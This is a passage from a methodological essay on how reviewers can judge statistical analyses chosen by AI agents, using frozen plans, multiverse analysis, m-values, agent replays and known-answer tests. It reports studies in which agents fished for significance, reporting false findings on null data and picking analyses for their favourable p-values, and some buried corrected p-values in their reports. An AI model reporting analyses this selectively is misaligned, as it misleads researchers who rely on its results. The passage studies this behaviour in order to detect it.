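3. The team freezes the estimand, the agent's code, the code for the reviewers' usual comparison, and the criterion for success. It also decides which result will be the main one if the new method succeeds.
4. The colleague runs both programs once on the real outcomes.
5. The team reports both results, whichever looks better.

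Shuffling the times in the first step also hides which kinds of task have steady times, which the agent needs to know to set its weights. The colleague could instead leave each time with its task, shuffle the labels for working with or without AI, and keep the true labels from the agent.

In the third step, the reviewers can check whether favouring steady tasks would change the estimand, as it did in the earlier example of routine and hard tasks. If it would, they should send the plan back before anyone knows which version gives the more attractive answer.

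The success criterion might be a standard error at least 15% smaller than the usual one, together with a false-positive rate close to 5% on a thousand fresh shuffles. With invented numbers, the final run might give these results:

| | Usual comparison | Weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Time with AI ÷ time without | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 95% interval | 0.84–1.02 | 0.87–1.02 |
| Standard error (log scale) | 0.050 | 0.040 |
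| p-value | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The weighted estimator's standard error is 20% smaller, so it succeeds if it also passed the shuffling test, even though its p-value is higher. A team that judged the methods by their p-values would have preferred the less precise one. The reviewers also know that 0.13 isn't the best of thirty attempts on the real data, because all the earlier attempts used shuffled data.

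If the agent's program crashes in the fourth step, someone has to repair it without changing the method. *Scientist World* (2026), a test environment for AI scientists, makes the method read-only before the hidden test. The agent then gets five turns to fix problems such as missing software packages, but can't see the hidden data.

### Whether a frozen plan prevents discovery

The main objection to freezing a plan is that an AI analyst is useful partly because it notices things nobody planned for. For example, it might discover from the real outcomes that AI slows down only the most experienced developers, and a frozen plan would seem to rule out following this up.

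The usual reply is that the agent may explore the real outcomes freely after the planned run, provided that the report labels the findings as exploratory and someone confirms them on later data. The plan itself can also include some flexibility. Vaccaro's template allows rules such as adding more context to the task if pilot accuracy falls below 20%.

Wei and colleagues built this kind of exploration into *CONFIRM*. When a claim fails, the agent can propose revised analyses, but it can't change the scientific question or the criteria for passing, and every attempt makes the correction for multiple tests stricter. One failed claim was that older healthy people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The version of the image-processing software varied with participants' age, and the plan hadn't adjusted for it. The agent added the adjustment, and the revised claim passed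 on both the data used for the search and participants not used in the search.

In one run, GPT-5.5 found 70 revisions that passed on the search data, but only 17% of the revisions tested on the untouched participants passed there. The test was demanding, since only 25% of the claims that had passed without revision also passed on these participants. Still, a team that reported all 70 revisions as confirmed findings would have greatly overstated its evidence.

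The reply is less satisfying when no later data will exist, as in a study of a single election, because an exploratory finding may then never be confirmed.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) makes the more basic objection that valid inference doesn't require preregistration. An analyst can use the data to choose a hypothesis and still get a valid test by allowing for how the choice was made. Suppose an analyst sees which of two groups has the higher average and then runs a one-sided test in that direction at the 5% level. If the groups don't really differ, the false-positive rate is 10%, because a large difference in either direction would count. The analyst can restore the 5% rate by calculating the p-value only among possible datasets in which the same group comes out ahead.

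Devezer and colleagues are right about this, but the correction requires knowing the analyst's rule for choosing an estimator. An agent that picks an estimator after reading ten rounds of results usually follows no rule that anyone can write as a formula. Freezing the plan is useful because reviewers then don't need to know the rule.

### A bad plan stays bad

Devezer and colleagues also warn that a researcher can preregister a poor plan and follow it faithfully. They simulated a preregistered test that assumed normally distributed data, and applied it to data from other distributions with no real difference between the groups. The false-positive rate exceeded the stated level at some significance thresholds. Blind analysis can help with this fault, because an analyst can see the shape of the distribution even when the outcomes are shuffled.

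Other faults can remain even after a plan is frozen and reviewed. Wei and colleagues tested *CONFIRM* and four other methods for deciding what to report, all on claims with frozen plans. They deliberately put a flaw in 150 of these claims. In 42 of them, the two groups came mostly from different scanning sites, so a difference between scanners could look like a difference between patients. The four other methods accepted 79–100% of these 42 claims. Two of the four relied on AI judges, which accepted the claims despite having figures that showed how strongly site was related to group.

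*CONFIRM* rejected all 42, because it has a fixed rule against leaving out a measured site or scanner variable that differs between the groups. Of all 150 flawed claims, it accepted at most 3%, compared with 23–38% for the other methods. The comparison favours *CONFIRM*, since Wei and colleagues designed the flaws to break the requirements it checks. *CONFIRM* also can't catch a confounding variable that nobody measured. Its strictest setting accepted only 41% of the claims that earlier literature supports, although most of those it withheld had failed to replicate in a second group of participants.

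Freezing the plan also wouldn't correct a standard error that leaves out the uncertainty in the weighted estimator's weights, because that fault doesn't depend on when the agent chose the estimator.

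## Measuring how selectively an analysis was chosen

Often nobody has frozen a plan. The agent in the coding trial has already analysed the completion times, settled on its weighted estimator and reported p = 0.02, so the reviewers have to judge that choice afterward. They can compare the result with those of other analyses of the same data, or rerun the agent on altered data to see whether its choice depends on how favourable the result looks.

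### Running every defensible analysis

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed running the analysis on all the reasonable versions of the dataset and reporting all the results, because each way of excluding, transforming and coding the raw data can lead to a different result. Researchers often vary the statistical model too, in which case the multiverse is the set of all defensible specifications for one question and dataset.

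The coding trial would have 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 120 specifications if it allowed three outlier rules, four time measures, two covariate sets and five estimators. Suppose 12 of them give p below 0.05, and 10 of those 12 use the weighted estimator. The reviewers would then know that the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of estimator, and they would no longer need to debate the outlier rules.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes a closely related procedure. The analyst lists the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then plots all the estimates, usually in order of size, above a grid that shows which choices produced each one. Finally, the analyst tests whether the curve as a whole is compatible with no effect.

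That last step is necessary because the specifications share most of their data, so 12 significant results out of 120 may be no more than chance would produce. *Specification Curve Analysis*, an online guide to the method, lists possible test statistics, such as the median effect or the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction. In a randomised trial, the analyst can shuffle the treatment labels, rerun all 120 specifications, and repeat this 500 times. If 90 of the 500 shuffles give at least 12 significant results, the p-value for the whole curve is 90/500 = 0.18.

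Agents have made this much cheaper. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied it to ten published papers from a management journal. For each paper, one agent listed the possible choices and another rated them before anyone had seen an estimate. A third agent ran the combinations that remained, and a fourth reviewed the code. Of 1,857 options, the rating agents judged 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. A typical paper took about three hours and $56.

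The share of specifications with the published sign ranged from 22% to 100%, and the share that also had p below 0.05 ranged from 0% to 78%. In one paper, the published conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, so a reader would have to accept that definition before accepting the conclusion.

### Which analyses belong in the set

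All of this depends on which specifications the analyst includes. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, asked what it means for options to be arbitrary rather than for one to be better justified. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) sets out the resulting three-way distinction. Some options are equivalent in principle and belong in the same multiverse. Others are not equivalent, often because they estimate different quantities. For the rest, nobody knows whether they are equivalent.

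In the coding trial, two slightly different cut-offs for outliers are probably equivalent, but the weighted estimator and the plain comparison may not be. If weighting changes the mix of tasks, the two methods estimate different quantities. If it doesn't, and the weighted estimator is more precise, the reviewers would be wrong to treat the plain comparison as equally good.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* also warns that including many questionable specifications can make a sound result look fragile. An analyst can make a fragile result look sound by adding many nearly identical specifications, which will all agree. In *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses...*, Heyman and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about selectively adding or omitting specifications, and propose that independent people help decide which to include.

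Removing unjustified specifications can change whether a result looks fragile. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) revisited three well-known multiverses and kept only the specifications that fit a defensible set of causal assumptions. One result still looked fragile. Another had looked unstable because of specifications with no causal justification. The paper reversed the verdict of fragility on the third.

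The number of specifications in a multiverse doesn't by itself show how selectively an analysis was chosen. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display multiverses, cites a political-science example with 3.6 billion specifications. It distinguishes researchers who look mainly at the spread of the estimates from those who use the multiverse to find and judge individual specifications. Reviewers of an unfamiliar method need to judge individual specifications, because they want to know whether a particular one is better than the rest.

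### The m-value

Miao and colleagues reduce the comparison to a single number. The m-value is the probability that another plausible analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If the reported result is t, then

m = 2 × min{share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t}.

The factor of 2 accounts for results that are extreme in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. The result can be an effect estimate or a z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error.

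Suppose the reviewers of the coding trial have 400 logged analyses by other agents, and 6 of them have a z-statistic at least as extreme as the weighted estimator's, in the same direction. The smaller tail is 6/400 = 0.015, and doubling it gives m = 0.03. If the 400 analyses were independent, the standard error of m would be about 0.012. But analyses from the same run resemble one another, so m would be much less certain if the 400 analyses came from four runs than if they came from forty.

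An m-value describes how the result would vary if the same data were analyzed differently, whereas a p-value describes how it would vary if the same analysis were run on new data. An m-value of 0.03 therefore doesn't mean that there is a 3% chance of a false positive.

To estimate m-values, Miao and colleagues use a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
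2. Several agents run under each persona, and the software logs every specification they fit, including those they don't report.
3. Other agents repair and review the logged analyses, and discard those with major errors.
4. The remaining results form the reference distribution, which the reviewers compare with the reported result.

For the immigration question, the researchers added 20 runs with a neutral persona to the 40 with opposing personas. Of roughly 6,000 specifications, 4,392 remained after review. The reference distribution cost about $100 to produce. Its middle 95% ran from a z-statistic of −5.3 to 2.9, so it included both strongly significant negative effects and significant positive ones.

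They then compared it with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been random draws from the same distribution, 5% would have had m below 0.05 and 1% would have had m below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human ones had m below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. This comparison is fairer than using the 5% baseline because significant results are naturally further out in the distribution.

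Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it has other possible explanations. They removed agents' analyses that had major errors but kept every human analysis from these teams that had a usable z-statistic. A human analysis with a standard error that was much too small would get an extreme z-statistic even if its team had tried nothing else. In addition, about 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

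### When a better method gives an unusual answer

A low m-value doesn't mean that an analysis is wrong, which is the main difficulty when the method is unfamiliar. In the coding trial, the reviewers' p-value of 0.11 corresponds to an absolute z-statistic of 1.60, and the agent's 0.02 corresponds to 2.33. Weighting could produce that increase by reducing the standard error by 31% without changing the estimate. If that reduction is real, the weighted estimator is an improvement, but it would still have an m-value of about 0.03 if few of the other 400 analyses used similar weights.

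A low m-value should lead to further checks. Reviewers can calculate it separately for the estimate and the z-statistic. If only the z-statistic is unusual, they should look closely at the standard error. If the estimate is unusual too, the agent may have changed the question, for instance by giving most of the weight to routine tasks.

A high m-value is limited evidence as well, because a result can look typical when every agent makes the same mistake. Gao and Xiao note that their method doesn't count specifications that no agent proposed. In their pilot study, the stock-exchange experiment that City Journal described, all 150 Claude Code agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend with ordinary linear regression. None used relative changes from one period to the next, although 58% of the human teams in an earlier study did. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they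 asked for an average change per year.

Miao and colleagues also told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. A fixed list like this can easily omit a new kind of estimator, and Balaji and colleagues argue that such omissions make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

The choice of agents and prompts also affects the reference distribution. Miao and colleagues rebuilt theirs with OpenAI's Codex and found that the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. The 7% on which they disagreed is about half as many analyses as the original version had flagged. Someone could also change the m-values by adding a persona with extreme views, without changing the data or the reported analysis.

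The personas may not work on newer models. In *Inference after coding agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich repeated the immigration experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original experiment, opposing personas again produced opposing results, and their average z-statistics differed by 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, the differences were 0.4 and 0.2, in the opposite direction from the personas' beliefs. No agent running on these newer models reported a significant result that matched its persona. If personas no longer make agents explore different analyses, reviewers can't rely on them to fill out a reference distribution.

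*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) avoids the problem by starting from a finite list of admissible specifications, without assuming that anyone drew them at random or that their frequencies are probabilities. This approach is more cautious, but it gives up the m-value.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues measure selection without listing any alternative analyses. Their method relies on the fact that a reviewer can reset an agent and run it again, which is impossible with a human analyst who has seen the data. For the coding trial, it would work as follows:

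1. The reviewers keep the original prompt, model, tools and settings. They also keep the code for the analysis that the agent chose, which gave p = 0.02.
2. They draw many random subsamples of the data.
3. They run the saved code on each subsample. If it gives a p-value of 0.02 or less, the subsample goes into a "favourable" group, and otherwise into an "unfavourable" one.
4. They start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from each group and let it choose its own analysis. Only then do they show it the original analysis and ask whether the two match.
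5. They compare how often the agent picks the original analysis when its p-value looks favourable with how often it picks it overall.

The ratio in the last step is the selection multiplier, λ. Write u for the reported p-value and p for the p-value that the saved code gives on a dataset. Then

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis | p ≤ u) / P(agent chooses the analysis).

The multiplier gives a corrected p-value directly. The reviewers need to know how often a result this extreme would occur without any effect, counting only the datasets on which the agent chooses this analysis. By Bayes' rule,

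P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen).

If the test is valid when fixed in advance, P(p ≤ u) = u under the null hypothesis. The rest of the right-hand side is λ, so

corrected p-value = u × λ.

Suppose the agent chooses the weighted estimator on 60% of the datasets where it gives p ≤ 0.02, and on 25% of datasets overall. Then λ = 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, and the adjusted p-value is 2.4 × 0.02 = 0.048.

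The overall rate weights each group by how often it would occur by chance, because the reviewers deliberately replay the agent on many more favourable subsamples than chance would supply. When there is no effect, a valid test gives p ≤ 0.02 2% of the time, so the favourable group gets a weight of 2%. In this example, the agent would choose the weighted estimator on 60% of favourable subsamples and 25% of subsamples overall, which implies a rate of about 24.3% on unfavourable ones (0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 24.3% ≈ 25%).

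If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the p-value, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If an agent instead runs 30 independent tests and always reports the smallest p-value, the chance that it is 0.02 or less is 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%, so λ is about 23. In principle, replaying can distinguish an agent that always chooses the weighted estimator from one that reports the smallest of 30 p-values, even if both reported p = 0.02.

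The subsamples have to look like ordinary data. The usual bootstrap draws rows with replacement, so some rows appear more than once, and an agent might notice this and change its analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore draw without replacement. In early tests, their agents still noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile them, so the researchers began updating the documentation for each subsample.

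### Tests on data with no effect

Gunsilius and colleagues invented a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured at 6 and 12 months. They generated 100 datasets in which the programme had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. In the prompt, they encouraged the agents to explore, explain their choice and discuss the alternatives.

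Claude Opus 5.5 reported a finding with p below 0.05 on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. All of these findings were false. Nobody told the agents to search for significance, although the word "compelling" is a fairly strong hint to do so.

The researchers tested the correction on GPT-6-Luna. They also tested it on data from three published studies, after shuffling the treatment or adding an imaginary one so that any effect found would be false. In further simulations, they gave the employment programme a real effect on employment after 12 months.

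| Data | Agent's own p-value significant | Significant after correction | Test fixed in advance significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Three real studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The corrected false-positive rates are close to 5%. The 5.1% rate comes from 5 of 99 datasets, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The typical multiplier in the simulated trial was between 17 and 19, so the agent was much more likely to choose an analysis when it looked significant.

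The last two rows show that the correction makes a real effect harder to detect. With the smaller effect, the corrected test gave a significant result in about half of the datasets, while a test fixed in advance gave one in nearly four-fifths. Part of this gap arose because the agent sometimes chose an outcome that the programme didn't affect. A team that can still fix its plan in advance should therefore do so.

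### Two published datasets

In the first application, GPT-6-Luna received the immigration survey data and a request from a pro-immigration think tank to lead with the "most compelling finding". It ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare, describing the extra regressions in its log as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". The p-value was 0.0123.

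In the replays, the agent chose this analysis again on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and on 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). These rates, weighted by 0.0123 and 0.9877, give an overall rate of 6.5%, so λ is about 2.4 and the corrected p-value is about 0.030. The result remains significant even after allowing for the limited number of replays.

Gunsilius and colleagues also calculated an m-value for this result, using 811 analyses from 60 other runs. It was 0.23, so the result was unremarkable among the analyses that the agents considered. The agent had nevertheless selected it partly for its p-value. The two measures don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions:

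| | m-value | Selection multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | the data | the prompt and the agent |
| What varies | the analysis | the data |
| What it measures | how unusual the result is among other analyses | how much the agent's choice depends on a favourable p-value |
| A better method that the agent always picks | may be low | 1 |
| A faulty method that the agent always picks | may be low or high | 1 |
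| Can assess a human analyst's result | yes | no |

The second application used data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which didn't. The researchers asked the agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant, with p = 0.025. Its multiplier was 1.72, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. With a margin for the limited number of replays, the upper bound was 0.052, so the result was no longer significant at the 5% level.

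Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the same data. It usually declined to lead with the most compelling result, and explained in one run that choosing the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It named Card and Krueger's study in 18.7% of its sessions, so it might have followed an analysis it remembered, but its multiplier was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. The same model had reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so reviewers can't measure an agent's multiplier on one project and reuse it for others.

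### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often correct for multiple tests on their own. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replaying the same agent gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

The agent's correction would be valid if the list of 26 tests had been fixed in advance and included everything the agent might have reported on other data. But the list included only the tests the agent happened to run. On subsamples of the same data, the number of tests varied from 6 to 194, and across all the replays the agent chose 129 different analyses. This is the same problem Gelman and Loken described. Correcting for 26 tests was already enough to eliminate the finding, even though the list was too short for the correction to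 be valid.

A correction for the full list would also be the same for every analysis. An analysis that the agent nearly always reports, whatever its p-value, needs hardly any correction, while one that the agent reports only when it is significant may need more than the length of the list implies. The multiplier measures how selectively the agent reports an analysis, and it is calculated separately for the one reported.

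In the simulated trials with no effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. Yet a reviewer who read only the opening of the report would usually have missed the corrected p-value, which appeared there for at most 25% of the significant findings. No agent gave the corrected p-value as the p-value of its single chosen finding.

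The agents' corrections also made some real effects non-significant. GPT-6.1-Sol chose the same analysis in 49 simulated datasets with a real effect. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other 9. After its own corrections, 30 of the 49 findings remained significant, whereas 39 did after a correction for how it chose that analysis.

### What the replay correction assumes

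The formula for the corrected p-value is correct only if the test is valid when fixed in advance. Common tests, such as t-tests on regression coefficients, usually meet this condition in large samples, but an unfamiliar method may not. Suppose the weighted estimator's standard error is too small, so that when AI makes no difference, the test gives p ≤ 0.02 on 8% of datasets instead of 2%. With a multiplier of 2.4, the corrected p-value should be 0.08 × 2.4 = 0.19, but the formula would give 0.02 × 2.4 = 0.048.

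If the agent chose this faulty estimator every time, λ would be 1 and the correction would leave the p-value at 0.02. Reviewers might conclude that the analysis is sound, but they would have learned only that the agent is consistent. The near-5% rates in the simulations are little evidence that the correction would work for this estimator, because they apply to familiar tests: the agents were instructed to use ordinary regressions with a standard formula for the standard error.

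Deciding what counts as a match raises a related problem. Gunsilius and colleagues match analyses by their statistical model and null hypothesis, and assume that the agent doesn't also choose among different ways of calculating the p-value. In the coding trial, the agent may have done just that. The reviewers should therefore count a replay as a match only if it also uses the same weights and the same formula for the standard error. Bayes' rule still applies with this stricter definition.

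The prompt also has to stay the same, and its author must not have revised it after seeing results. If a colleague tried five prompts and kept the one that led to p = 0.02, replaying the agent with that prompt would measure the agent's selection but not the colleague's.

The agent's selection behaviour must also be stable across sample sizes. In the simulated trials, each subsample had 200 participants and the full dataset had 2,000. If an agent is more selective with the full data than with a tenth of it, the multiplier will be too small, and more replays won't correct it. The subsamples also have to keep related records together. For the immigration data, the researchers sampled whole countries, using 16 of the 46 in each subsample. In the coding trial, the reviewers would have to sample whole developers, which might leave very little data if only a few took part.

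Replaying is expensive because each replay is a complete analysis. The main test on real studies used 240 replays per result, which would cost about $400 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid.

Even then, the agent has to choose the original analysis often enough to measure, and it may rarely choose an unusual method. If an agent arrives at its weighted estimator once in every 200 runs, 240 replays will produce about one match. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials with no effect, none of the 640 replays chose the original analysis again, so the multiplier could not be estimated. A narrower prompt makes repeats more likely, but the team has to write it before the agent sees the data.

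## Testing the method where the answer is known

Replaying the agent shows how selectively it chose the weighted estimator, but a faulty estimator still has a selection multiplier of 1 if the agent always picks it. To find out whether the estimator works, the reviewers can run a known-answer test, which applies it to data where they already know the true result. They don't need to understand the method, because they only have to compare its output with the truth, much as people check an unfamiliar scale with objects of known weight. This comparison lets them measure the error and calibration that define a real improvement.

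### Scrambled outcomes

The easiest check is to run the agent's program on data with the effect removed. In the coding trial, the reviewers can do this by shuffling the labels that record whether a developer worked with AI, separately for each developer. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the outcomes, so every significant result is a false positive. Over 1,000 shuffles, a valid test at the 5% level should give about 50 false positives, with a standard deviation of about 7 (√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95)). A count of 45 or 60 would be unremarkable, but 190 would be a clear failure.

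The shuffle has to assign treatments the same way the study did. In the earlier example of 20 school classes, researchers assigned whole classes to a teaching programme, and the agent wrongly treated the pupils as unrelated. Shuffling whole classes would expose this mistake, because about 42% of the results would be significant. But if the shuffle reassigned pupils individually, classmates would no longer share a programme, so the agent's formula would be roughly right and the test would miss the mistake.

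Reviewers can also test the whole agent, letting it choose its method anew on each run. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. It answered each question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), 100 times with the real data and 100 times after they had shuffled every column. They trusted a "yes" only if the average answer on the real data was clearly above 50 and the answers overlapped little with those on the shuffled data. Five of the 11 datasets passed.

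Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported for the other six datasets. The agent's average answer on the real data was already "no" for five of them, so their conclusion disagrees with the agent only on the sixth, a dataset on schools. There the agent leaned towards "yes", with an average of 55.8, but its answers were too similar to the ones it gave on noise.

### Planted effects

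A method that never reports anything would pass every scrambling test, so reviewers also need data that contain an effect. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured both false positives and missed effects. Each of four agents received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and reported whether its own model would forecast later returns better than the average of past returns. In 110 datasets, none of the predictors had any connection with returns, but the agents reported success in 16–44% of them. A conventional test that corrected for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8%.

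In other datasets, one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns. Two of the agents detected it more often than the conventional test but also produced more false positives. When Liu loosened the conventional test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's, none of the three commercial agents clearly beat it, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B did worse. Reviewers should therefore compare detection rates at equal false-positive rates before accepting that an agent's method finds more effects.

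Liu then told the commercial agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried.

| | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Effects detected, no rule | Effects detected, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
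| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Sol had almost stopped finding real effects, while a conventional test with a false-positive rate of 1% would have detected about 25% of them. On scrambled data alone, Sol would still look like the best of the three under the rule.

In the coding trial, the reviewers can plant an effect by shuffling the labels and then multiplying every completion time labelled "with AI" by 0.92, which makes the true ratio 0.92. Over many such datasets, they can measure each method's bias, mean squared error and coverage, which is the share of 95% intervals that contain 0.92.

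They should also plant an effect that varies across tasks. If AI cuts the time for every task by 8%, any weighting of the tasks gives the same answer, so an estimator that weights the tasks wrongly will still pass. But if AI multiplies times by 0.82 on routine tasks and by 1.10 on hard ones, as in the earlier example, the ratio over all tasks is 0.95, and an estimator that gives routine tasks 80% of the weight will consistently return about 0.87.

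### A worked example of interval coverage

Suppose the reviewers run both methods on 1,000 simulated datasets with a uniform 8% saving and get these invented results, on the log scale:

| | Usual comparison | Weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average stated standard error | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Actual standard deviation of the estimates | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 95% intervals that contain the truth | 950 of 1,000 | 810 of 1,000 |

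The weighted estimator's coverage is 81% instead of 95%. This figure comes from a limited number of datasets, so it has a simulation error of its own:

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

The true coverage is therefore probably between 78.6% and 83.4%. If it were 95%, the simulation error would be 0.7 points, and the observed 81% would be too low by about 20 times that amount. Even 100 datasets would have been enough to reject this method, but distinguishing 94% coverage from 95% would take about 10,000.

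The agent's method is no more precise than the usual comparison. Its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.051, close to the reviewers' standard error of 0.050. The method's reported standard error of 0.034 is 32% smaller than the reviewers' only because it understates the uncertainty by a third. The agent's 95% interval therefore extends 1.96 × 0.034 = 0.067 on either side of the estimate, which is only 1.31 true standard errors. A normally distributed estimate falls that close to the truth 81% of the time.

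The reviewers can now reinterpret the original result. If the estimate in the real trial was −0.08, the stated standard error gives 0.08/0.034 = 2.35 and a p-value of 0.02. The true standard error gives 0.08/0.051 = 1.57 and a p-value of 0.12, almost the same as the reviewers' own 0.11. They can make this correction without knowing why the stated standard error is too small.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods for putting intervals around pass-or-fail scores from small AI evaluations. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were about 12% narrower on average than Wilson intervals, which come from a standard formula for proportions. But the bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 82.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the Wilson intervals. With 15 cases, the bootstrap figure fell to 69%. It was 91% overall on data from real evaluations,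 so the size of the shortfall depended on the test data.

Coverage alone is not enough, because an analyst can achieve it by making every interval very wide. The better of two methods has narrower intervals that still contain the truth as often as they should.

### Negative controls

Scrambling works best when researchers assigned the treatment at random. In an observational study, people who take a drug differ from people who don't, and scrambling removes that difference along with any effect of the drug, so a biased method can pass the test. A negative control is a real comparison in which no effect is possible, so it keeps the difference. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* mentions a study of influenza vaccination that measured hospital admissions for injury. The vaccine can't plausibly prevent injuries, so an apparent benefit would suggest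 that healthier or more careful people are more likely to get vaccinated.

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, tested whole study designs using negative controls, which are drugs that, as far as anyone knows, don't cause the outcome being studied. They closely imitated two published drug-safety papers, one on the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury, and one on the antidepressant sertraline and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Then they applied the same designs to the negative controls.

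| Design | Harmless drugs with p < 0.05 | After calibration | Original drug's odds ratio | Its calibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort (isoniazid) | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| Case–control (sertraline) | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled (sertraline) | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 2.1* | 0.84 |

*An incidence rate ratio, from comparing periods on and off the drug in the same patients.

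All three original results had p-values below 0.001. To calibrate them, Schuemie and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the bias in the harmless drugs' estimates, with mean μ and standard deviation σ on the log scale. They then compared each new estimate y, with standard error s, against that distribution instead of against zero:

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

For isoniazid, the log odds ratio was 1.39 with a standard error of about 0.20, and the harmless drugs had μ = −0.05 and σ = 0.54. So z = 1.44/0.58 ≈ 2.5, and the p-value is about 0.01. In the case–control study, μ was 0.90, so the typical harmless drug had an odds ratio of about 2.5. Sertraline's odds ratio of 2.2 is unremarkable by comparison, however small its standard error. A larger database would reduce the standard error but not σ, so it wouldn't make the finding significant.

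The same thing can happen when the bias is slight. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, the typical bias was about 6%, yet 10 of the 22 negative controls were significant at a strict threshold. After calibration, none of the controls was significant, and neither was the link the study had found between recorded stress and one skin disease.

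Schuemie and colleagues estimated that at least 54% of the significant results in the abstracts of similar observational studies would lose significance after calibration. This estimate is rough because they had to assume how biased those other studies were. They also expect calibration to miss many more real effects, because it widens the uncertainty for every drug. A team comparing two methods can use the controls more directly, by running both methods on them and seeing which one has μ and σ closer to zero.

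Negative controls are informative only if they share the biases of the real question. In nutrition research, Schuemie and colleagues give the last digit of a person's zip code as a bad control, because nothing about diet or health would influence it, whereas another food would be a good control.

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, compared 17 depression treatments using insurance records. Their 52 negative controls included ingrown nails, which no depression treatment should cause. They also made positive controls by adding simulated cases until the risk was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high. This let them measure how often their confidence intervals contained the true effect, and correct the intervals accordingly.

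Their calibrated results agreed with four of five findings from randomised trials. The exception was the finding that the antidepressant bupropion causes fewer sexual side effects than drugs such as sertraline. In one database, the calibrated risk of decreased libido was 43% higher with bupropion (interval 9% to 89%). Doctors may have prescribed bupropion to patients who already had this problem. A test using ingrown nails wouldn't detect that, because doctors don't consider ingrown nails when they choose an antidepressant.

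### Comparison with a randomised experiment

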